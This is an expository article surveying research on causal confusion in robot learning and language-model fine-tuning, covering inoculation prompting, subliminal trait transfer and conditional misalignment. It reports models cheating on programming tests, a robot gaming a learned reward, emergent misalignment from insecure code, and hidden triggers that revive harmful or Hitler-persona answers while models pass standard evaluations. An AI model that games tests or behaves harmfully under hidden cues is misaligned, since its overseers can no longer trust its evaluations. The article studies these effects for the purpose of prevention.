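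Peng and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, few of whom had worked with machine learning. They collected 240 responses in three simulated environments: a simple navigation task, a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, and a tabletop with a robot arm. When people saw the counterfactual, they were significantly more likely to identify the feature that had caused the failure than when they saw only the failed run. The improvement was largest on the tabletop, which had the most features to choose from.

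People also had to judge whether a feature should matter. When the task depended on the feature, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected a counterfactual with another color 79% of the time. Acting on the other 21% of answers would train the robot to ignore a feature that matters to the task.

More accurate answers led to better policies after fine-tuning. However, a program supplied the demonstrations, and the fine-tuning experiments reproduced people's overall accuracy without using each person's answers directly. The study therefore shows that people can answer the question, but it doesn't test a user teaching a robot from start to finish.

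The method also needs a list of features that might change and an editor that can change each one realistically, which is harder in a cluttered kitchen than in a simulation. It treats each feature as either fully relevant or fully irrelevant, so a user can't say that blue and green are acceptable but red is not.

### Gaze, markers and guesses about what the teacher meant

People can indicate what matters by where they look, without answering any questions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Recording gaze requires an eye tracker but little extra effort from the person, and the robot doesn't need gaze data after training.

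Where a person is looking at one instant doesn't fully show what they are using. They may glance at a pedestrian, remember where the pedestrian is and look elsewhere. People also tend to look at things shortly before they become important. For each frame, Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore combine the places where the person looked just before, during and just after it. The earlier and later places count less, and the program blurs them more because the objects may have moved. Rapid eye movements between two places mostly disappear from the result because they are too brief to contribute much.

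The mathematical argument assumes that changing a nuisance, such as the brake light, does not change where the expert looks. If so, a policy that depends only on the expert's gaze must ignore the nuisance. Such a policy could still be useless, because a gaze pattern shows that the driver looked at the traffic light but not that it was red. The method therefore only encourages the network to match the gaze and still trains it to predict the driver's actions, so the nuisance can still influence it.

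In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) mention other tools that help people while they teach: augmented reality, devices that give feedback by touch, and the physical markers used in a 2025 method called CIVIL. Their own method, Counter-BC, needs only the teacher's demonstrations. It assumes that the teacher had a simple rule in mind and performed it imperfectly.

Counter-BC lets the policy choose any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one, and training rewards it for settling confidently on one of them. Suppose a person moves a joystick by 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 at three almost identical moments in a game. With Δ at 0.4, an action of 0.6 is acceptable at all three, so the policy can learn one response instead of three.

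Sagheb and Losey tested this with 20 people who each spent two minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center. Across 50 rounds of training and testing with different amounts of data, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with plain cloning or two other methods for imperfect demonstrations.

Counter-BC is suited to removing accidents that vary from one moment to the next. If every player always hit the puck slightly to the left, that habit would look like part of the simple rule, and nothing in the method would remove it. Counter-BC can also remove things the teacher intended. A large Δ smooths away details of the task, and if a teacher passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the robot will probably learn only one of the two.

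### Choosing the better of two runs

People can also correct a robot by comparing two of its runs and saying which one they prefer. A program uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each run a score, and the robot then learns by trial and error to get high scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two runs, the usual formula for the probability that the person prefers B is

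e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

With scores of 1 and 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

This feedback reveals even less about reasons than a push does, and the reward model may explain the choices by an incidental feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. A program that knew the true reward made 52,326 comparisons for each task, so human error played no part in the main results:

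| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the unsuccessful robot higher than the one trained with the true reward, so the failures did not come from poor trial-and-error learning. As with the copycat policies, the reward model was accurate on held-out data, and the problem appeared only when the robot's own behavior led it into unfamiliar situations.

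In the reaching task, high speeds were slightly more common in good runs than in bad ones. The reward model therefore gave a small bonus for speed, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion", meaning causal confusion that occurs while a reward model is learning.

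The feeding robot made a subtler mistake. In nearly all the runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, so that 10 centimeters behind the mouth is −10. When the spoon is in front, "make d as low as possible" and "make d close to zero" rank the runs in the same way. Only the second rule is right, but the reward model learned something like the first, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

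Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are irrelevant and removing those from the reward model's input. Removing all the irrelevant features greatly improved performance in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, because the confusion there involved the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter. A person asked whether that distance is relevant would rightly say yes, and the robot would still move the spoon behind the head. Runs that approached from behind would work better, because they would separate the two rules.

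People can also help by naming a feature that matters. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for scratching an itch, which requires moving the contact point far enough each time without pressing too hard. The model's inputs included all the necessary measurements, but it failed even with more data. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that indicated whether a scratch had taken place.

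Omitting information that influenced the choices can also make the robot fail. When the reward model for the feeding task received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. Errors in the comparisons also made the robots perform much worse, although the reward models remained accurate on new comparisons. In one of these experiments, the simulated person chose the wrong run 10% of the time.

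### The teacher's time and attention

The correction that takes the teacher the least effort is not always the most informative. A comparison takes a few seconds, but at five seconds each, 52,326 comparisons would take a person about 73 hours. Guo and colleagues needed only two hours of takeovers for three kinds of plug, but the operator had to have suitable equipment, watch the robot and know how to do the task. A push requires less skill, though the person has to be within reach of the arm. In Peng and colleagues' method, the user provides one demonstration and one answer per failure, and much of the remaining work is done by whoever builds the list of features and the image editor.

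Statements are the most efficient when they apply, because a single answer can replace dozens of demonstrations. But they depend heavily on what people notice. The counterfactuals help by pointing out a feature the user might have missed, though only if that feature is on the list. When the cause is something else, such as an object in an unfamiliar position, the correct answer is that none of the listed features is responsible, and the robot has only the user's one demonstration to learn from.

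A person can take over from a robot or push it without identifying the incidental feature it relies on. An operator can move a plug into its socket without knowing whether the robot missed because of the lighting or the camera angle. But the person still has to notice that something is going wrong, and a robot that relies on an incidental feature can work perfectly while that feature stays in place. Someone watching the mug-fetching robot in the factory would have had nothing to correct.

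A statement may also have a narrower effect than the person expects. Children who had learned to name an adult's silly steps still copied such steps on a new box. When a user tells Peng and colleagues' robot that the material of a mug is irrelevant, the new training examples vary only the material, so they don't teach the robot to ignore the color of the table.

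## Language models fine-tuned on examples with an unwanted trait

Peng and colleagues' robot needed new training examples before a person's answer could change its behavior. With a language model, a developer can add that information to the existing examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on correct answers to short math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits and showed them even when answering questions unrelated to math.

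Suppose the developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, and no example shows one without the other. Tan and colleagues put the line "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem and left the problems and answers unchanged, a method they call inoculation prompting. When they tested the resulting model without that line, it answered in English and still often used capitals. When they trained with "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

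In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the line about Spanish to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French. Adding a line about French to the French examples had the opposite effect.

In GPT-4.1, the line about Spanish also weakened the model's tendency to write in capitals, for reasons Tan and colleagues could not explain. They report that this side effect did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. But Qwen gave capitalized English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, and 35% of the time when the prompt did not.

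### Why asking for a trait can suppress it

Fine-tuning on example answers is a form of behavioral cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the model most at the tokens in the examples to which it assigned the lowest probability.

Suppose the model would begin a math answer in Spanish with probability p = 0.01. If the choice is just between Spanish and English, the push toward Spanish during fine-tuning is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99. If the added line raises p to 0.98, 1 − p falls to 0.02 and the push becomes about 50 times weaker. The line doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push toward capitals stays as strong as before.

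Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the instruction to speak Spanish accounts for the Spanish in the training examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. A blanket may similarly account for an adult's odd head touch. They tracked this effect while training Qwen, using ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. When the training prompts included the instruction, the probability of answers like "WATER" quickly approached 1, while the probability of answers like "Agua" soon stopped rising.

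A stricter test of the explanation used emergent misalignment, a more serious side effect in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the examples also share the persona of someone who hides flaws on purpose, and that training makes this persona more likely for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the general misalignment did not appear.

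Tan and colleagues tested four lines of text, each placed before the insecure code during training. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misalignment, and so did a line about code that often contains a subtle error. A placebo that closely resembled the second line but didn't mention errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless marker. The model trained with the first line still wrote insecure code, the narrow habit the researchers wanted to preserve.

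They also gave meanings to otherwise uninformative lines. First they taught Qwen to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of these lines before each problem. "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as the direct instruction, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. In another version, Alice spoke German, and "You are Alice" kept the German from spreading to Bob. The line did not do this when the researchers skipped the first stage, so its effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with it.

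Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a rival explanation. A fixed line before every example may tie everything the model learns to that line, including traits the line does not mention. Removing the line would then weaken all of those traits, which might be why GPT-4.1 lost some of its capitals. This would also fit the fact that suppressed traits can return under certain prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) connects their return with how similarly the model represents those prompts and the training prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the placebo line was also present in every example and did not suppress the misalignment.

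### Code that passes only the given test

At about the same time, another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to cheat at programming. Suppose a model has to write a function that doubles a number, and the only test checks that 3 becomes 6. A function that always returns 6 passes the test without solving the problem.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, using solutions that all cheated like this. For some models, the training prompts asked for cheating, for example for code that should "only work on the provided test case". The researchers then gave the models new problems without this request and checked their programs on two hidden tests as well as the visible one. All the inoculated models cheated less than a model trained on unchanged prompts. With two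 of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, although the training data contained no honest solutions. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the dishonest ones. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse.

Another of their experiments is more like the brake light example, because the incidental feature was a cue in the input. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance made it rely on that cue less in the test. The best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about a different concept,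 such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a prompt before training. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behavior in the original model, then how well it suppressed that behavior after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two measures was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies to Reddit posts, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users' wrong answers in math and for cheating by another model, Mixtral. The proposed mechanism predicts this correlation, since a prompt that brings out the behavior also makes the examples less surprising.

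The rule did not hold for Qwen 2. None of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before fine-tuning, yet some of them worked well. The prompts may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to show up in the model's answers.

Small differences in wording can also matter. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced unwarranted agreement much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." In Tan and colleagues' tests, "You are malicious" prevented nearly all emergent misalignment, but "You are evil" was much less effective. A developer therefore has to try several wordings. Using an inoculation prompt on data without the unwanted behavior seems to do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues tried this, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, though the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

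### Changing the model's internal state during training

Developers can also act on the trait inside the network. At each step, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can often find a direction v that corresponds to a trait, for example by averaging h when the model shows the trait and subtracting the average when it does not. If v has length 1, two methods change h during fine-tuning in opposite ways:

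concept ablation fine-tuning: h − (h·v)v

preventative steering: h + cv

Here h·v measures how much of the trait's direction is in h, and c is a constant. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and c is 5, ablation gives (0, 4) and steering gives (8, 4). Ablation prevents the model from using the concept during training. Steering adds the trait's direction during training, so the model's weights need to change less to produce the trait. After training, the developer stops adding the vector, just as they remove the inoculation line from the prompt.

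In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models against sycophancy and hallucination. They found that the method also changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. According to them, earlier checks of the method had measured only whether the model kept its general knowledge.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to ablation because it removes the concept even where the model needs it for the task. They also point out that the developer has to know which concept to remove. Their own method, GRASP, looks for the unwanted trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights.

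It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and inexpensive way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α scales the change. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights, but with r = 8, B and A together contain 64,000.

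GRASP works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
2. For each table, find the single strongest direction in the change, uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of length 1.
3. Discard the change and fine-tune the original model again. At each step, remove the part of the update g that lies in that direction, which leaves g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The method assumes that the unwanted trait is the same in every example, while the task varies. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes the weights by 1 in the trait's direction and by 2 in one of 20 task directions, with five examples for each task direction. The pushes toward the trait add up to 100, but those in any one task direction add up to 10. The trait therefore stands out, even though each push toward it is weaker.

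Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a large coding model trained to write insecure code. Writing such code counted as the task, and harmful answers to general questions as the side effect:

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Insecure code on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first version | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second version | 2.4% | 87.3% |
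| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

They also fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from politically right-leaning posts. This raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP lowered it to 0.397. The advice was more substantial with GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 instead of 0.77. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence that GRASP preserves what the developer wants.

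GRASP finds a trait that is uniform and surprising, but the developer may want to keep it. In the capitalized Spanish answers, both the capitals and the Spanish are uniform and surprising, and the weights can't show which one the developer wants to keep. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and judging whether to remove it.

### What the teacher must know in advance

An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait, but it can be partly vague. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. Every request for insecure code contained a secret marker, and after ordinary training the marker made the model give harmful answers. To prevent this, they added a line to the training examples stating that the assistant was malicious only when a request contained "an unusual token". This greatly weakened the marker's effect, even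 though the line did not identify the marker or the examples that contained it. Lines that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

Prompting works only if the model can and will follow the prompt. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter, called an inoculation adapter, trained on separate examples that show only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and keep it fixed while they train a second adapter on the task. After training, they remove the inoculation adapter and keep the second one.

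One test combined French with a cipher that shifts each letter by a different amount, so that "chat", the French word for cat, becomes "jpjd". The developer wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the original model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to prevent the model from learning it. With an adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although its task examples contained no ordinary French. Adapters also suppressed hate speech, which the model had refused to produce when prompted.

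Across nine tests, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones than prompts or steering did. Two other versions, which adjust the adapter's strength during training, preserved more and suppressed less. Concept ablation did worse than the adapters on average, but the margins of error were wide, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain. An adapter with random weights had no useful effect, but one trained on an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. That result fits the idea that a model can tie what it learns to anything that is always present in training.

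Stratified inoculation prompting gives the model contrasting examples by putting the inoculation prompt before those that show the unwanted trait and ordinary prompts before those that don't. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this on datasets in which 95% of the examples showed both the wanted and unwanted traits and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They varied the ordinary prompts and repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training examples. Across six tests, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than ordinary inoculation and preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt helped less.

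The teacher has to recognize which examples are clean. Mistaking an example with the unwanted trait for a clean one made the trait appear much more often after training, while the opposite mistake made little difference, so a teacher who is unsure should inoculate.

A third variant prepares the model before it sees the unwanted examples. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a "quarantine" mode. The marker first had to acquire a meaning, as with Alice, so they trained a model on about 300 million tokens of text describing AI systems that give unsafe answers in this mode and behave normally outside it. Then they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using prompts that put it in this mode. Without the token, 21% of its answers to new questions about money, health and sport were harmful, compared with 49% for a model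 fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the descriptions.

Ordinary inoculation prompts still led to fewer harmful answers to such questions and better preserved wanted traits. The benefit of the extra training was also unreliable in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so it is hard to justify so far.

| Method | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait, and a model that responds to it |
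| Concept ablation or preventative steering | A direction in the model's internal state that represents the trait |
| Inoculation adapter | Separate examples that show only the trait |
| Stratified prompts | A description of the trait, and a few examples that certainly lack it |
| Learned marker | A general idea of the unwanted behavior before the final stages of training |
| GRASP | No description, but a judgment about what the method has found |

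### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Sometimes nobody can describe the trait because nothing in the examples reveals it. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives a prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
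2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever receiving the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

Tan and colleagues repeated this with owls and about 30,000 lists. GPT-4.1 originally named the owl about 10% of the time, and the student named it 25% of the time. A person checking the lists for references to owls would find none.

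The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same base model. For example, Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher had answered a broad range of questions.

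The effects can go beyond the trait the researchers gave the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's number lists often strengthens related traits too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favorite animal more often. Preferences for a color or style did not carry over to the images.

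### How the preference gets across

One early explanation was that some tokens are entangled, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that training lines that mentioned owls prevented the student from picking up the preference, even a line telling the model that it hated owls, but a line about loving birds did not. However, Schrodi and colleagues found that the student still picked up the preference when they left out the entangled numbers. They traced the effect to places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different digits.

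Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how those digits could affect the student. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's internal state in a fairly constant direction, which they calculate as

v_teacher = average of (state with the owl prompt − state with a neutral prompt).

The shift that makes the teacher favor owls also changes which digits it tends to produce. A student that starts with the same weights can match those digits by shifting its own state in the same direction, which makes it favor owls too. Another model represents owls and digits differently, so learning the same digits need not lead it to favor owls.

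Several experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without any prompt about the animal, students acquired the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals, the preferences that students picked up were mostly those that a steering vector could produce directly (correlation 0.75), which would explain why some preferences pass on and others do not.

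*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives further evidence that the signal depends on details of the weights unrelated to meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

A single shift in a model's activations does not explain everything a student learns from a teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on abilities that a simple prompt does not produce. They trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find reached 48.8%. When the count was higher than any in the training examples, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steering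 vector gave no correct answers.

In a second experiment, the teacher was trained to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists did this for 23.5% of such requests and for none with a man's name. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated in chess games that it could not otherwise win. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some of these results required a stronger form of training, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens instead of just the token the teacher chose.

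### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. The effect rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. With a teacher that favored wolves, Qwen students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

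It also depended on an apparently trivial part of the prompt, the line that tells the model its name. These are the results for wolves at rank 32, where the original rate was 8.9%:

| Line during training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with no line | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
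| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

So the student's preference for wolves was tied to an incidental feature of its training. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the LoRA adapter only while the model processed the word "Qwen".

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, so the two accounts are compatible, with one describing what the student learns and the other the conditions under which it learns it. The effect also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found no effect with the simplest optimizer, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated its updates and outweighed the small but consistent push toward the teacher's shift. More common optimizers prevent this by scaling each weight's update separately.

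Calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA still seems too strong. Hu and colleagues found the teacher's trait in number lists that had no effect on students under the usual LoRA training. They then either added extra tokens to the student's prompt or adjusted only the table that turns tokens into numbers. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had shown none. So the data contains information about the trait, and the training method affects whether the student picks it up. The claim is also hard to check for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, because many developers use it.

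### Putting the hidden trait into words

Hu and colleagues developed a way to find the trait before training a student. They proved that if a teacher's answers came from a hidden prompt, no other prompt makes those answers more probable on average. A developer can therefore keep the model's weights fixed and search for the prompt that best predicts the data.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the SALVE method first uses ordinary training to find 128 artificial tokens that make the data as probable as possible. These tokens are lists of numbers that need not match any words. SALVE then prompts the same model to express them in words, building the description one sentence at a time and keeping the versions that predict the data best.

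Researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt for cats described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Another method, in which a separate language model was given examples of the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, never identified the animal. SALVE also recovered traits such as sycophancy from real preference data that the researchers had selected to favor those traits.

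The proof assumes that the data include all of the teacher's answers, but the experiments used filtered answers. Most of the tests also used teachers prompted to have a simple preference. Amjith and colleagues instead identify the trait from the weights of a trained student. They succeeded for nearly every student, but the method works only after training.

A developer who knows the trait before training can try to inoculate against it, as Tan and colleagues did with a love of owls. The description of the trait may have to be exact, since their line about loving birds did not work.

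## Testing whether an incidental feature has been dropped

A developer who has inoculated a model against an unwanted trait usually tests it by removing the inoculation prompt and asking ordinary questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can pass this test and still have the trait. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. The resulting models never gave their name as Hitler without the inoculation prompt, but did so about 90% of the time with it. Dubiński and colleagues use "conditional misalignment" for misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from training.

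### A persona that came back with the prompt

The training data came from earlier work by Betley and colleagues. In 90 examples, a user asks a personal question and the assistant answers as Hitler might have, for example by naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Each of these questions also asks the assistant to put its answer between a start marker and an end marker. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary requests and math problems. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question asked for the markers, and behaved normally when it did not.

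Dubiński and colleagues tried two inoculation prompts in separate experiments. One told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The other was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models for their names, always requesting the markers:

| Prompt during the test | No inoculation | Inoculated with "20th-century person" | Inoculated with "unexpected character" |
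|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The "unexpected character" prompt | 0% | – | Nearly 100% |
| The "20th-century person" prompt | – | 90% | – |

After inoculation with the "20th-century person" prompt, only close paraphrases of it revived the persona. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt kept the rate at zero. Results were less predictable after inoculation with the "unexpected character" prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" revived the persona in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" revived it at a substantial rate.

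Inoculation can't fully explain these results, because "be funny" also raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation. The "unexpected character" prompt is better evidence of inoculation's effect, because it suppressed the persona completely in models without inoculation but brought it out almost every time in models trained with that prompt.

### Other treatments that passed the usual test

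Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with other treatments for emergent misalignment. The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with 100 answers to each. They repeated it with cues from the training data:

| Treatment | Model | Harmful answers, usual questions | Harmful answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
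| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| Requesting the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

For the recipes, the cue was the sea. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. For the two treatments with helpful chat, the cue was a request to write the answer as a Python string. For the teaching data, it was a note saying the user was preparing a class.

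Very little harmless data was enough to hide the problem. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were harmful, but 25.0% were harmful when the cue was present. Training on helpful chats afterward came closest to removing the trait. It left 0.41% of answers harmful, or about ten of 2,400, mostly in response to two of the eight questions. The teaching data also had almost no effect on GPT-4o, with 0.3% of answers harmful after the cue.

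These experiments trained models on fixed sets of answers, many of them written by other models. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90% in tests without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried something closer to that setting, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They restored the inoculation prompt and counted harmful answers to the usual questions:

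| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time after training on another model's reasoning and answers, compared with 6.3% after training on the answers alone. None of these changes brought the rate to zero. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself, so the size of the problem there is still uncertain.

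### Which prompts revive a trait

A developer can't try every prompt, so it helps to know which ones are most likely to revive a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests a way to predict this from the model's hidden states. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmful advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions without a prompt and to 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

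They recorded the model's internal state h just before it began each answer. They compared this with μ, the average state over the inoculated training examples, using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (h · μ) / (length of h × length of μ)

A value of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. For each test prompt, they averaged this value over a set of questions. They then used different questions to measure how often the prompt revived the trait. They did the same for models inoculated against writing in capitals. For comparison, they also measured how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. These are the rank correlations with how strongly the prompts revived the trait:

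| Trait and model | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations probably arise because the test included prompts with instructions not to use capitals. These prompts are worded like the inoculation prompt but have the opposite meaning.

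A developer could use this measure to rank a long list of prompts and test the most suspicious ones first. But it can only rank prompts that someone has thought of, and it requires access to the model's internal states and the training examples. The evidence covers one model family and two traits, and it is correlational, so it doesn't show that the similar internal state causes the trait to return. The researchers used the network layer with the highest correlation, and a developer would have to find the right layer for a new model.

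Bejjani, whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, found that in a small Llama model, the inoculation prompts that best suppressed harmful answers also revived them most strongly. A developer who picks the most effective inoculation prompt may therefore also be picking the strongest trigger for those answers.
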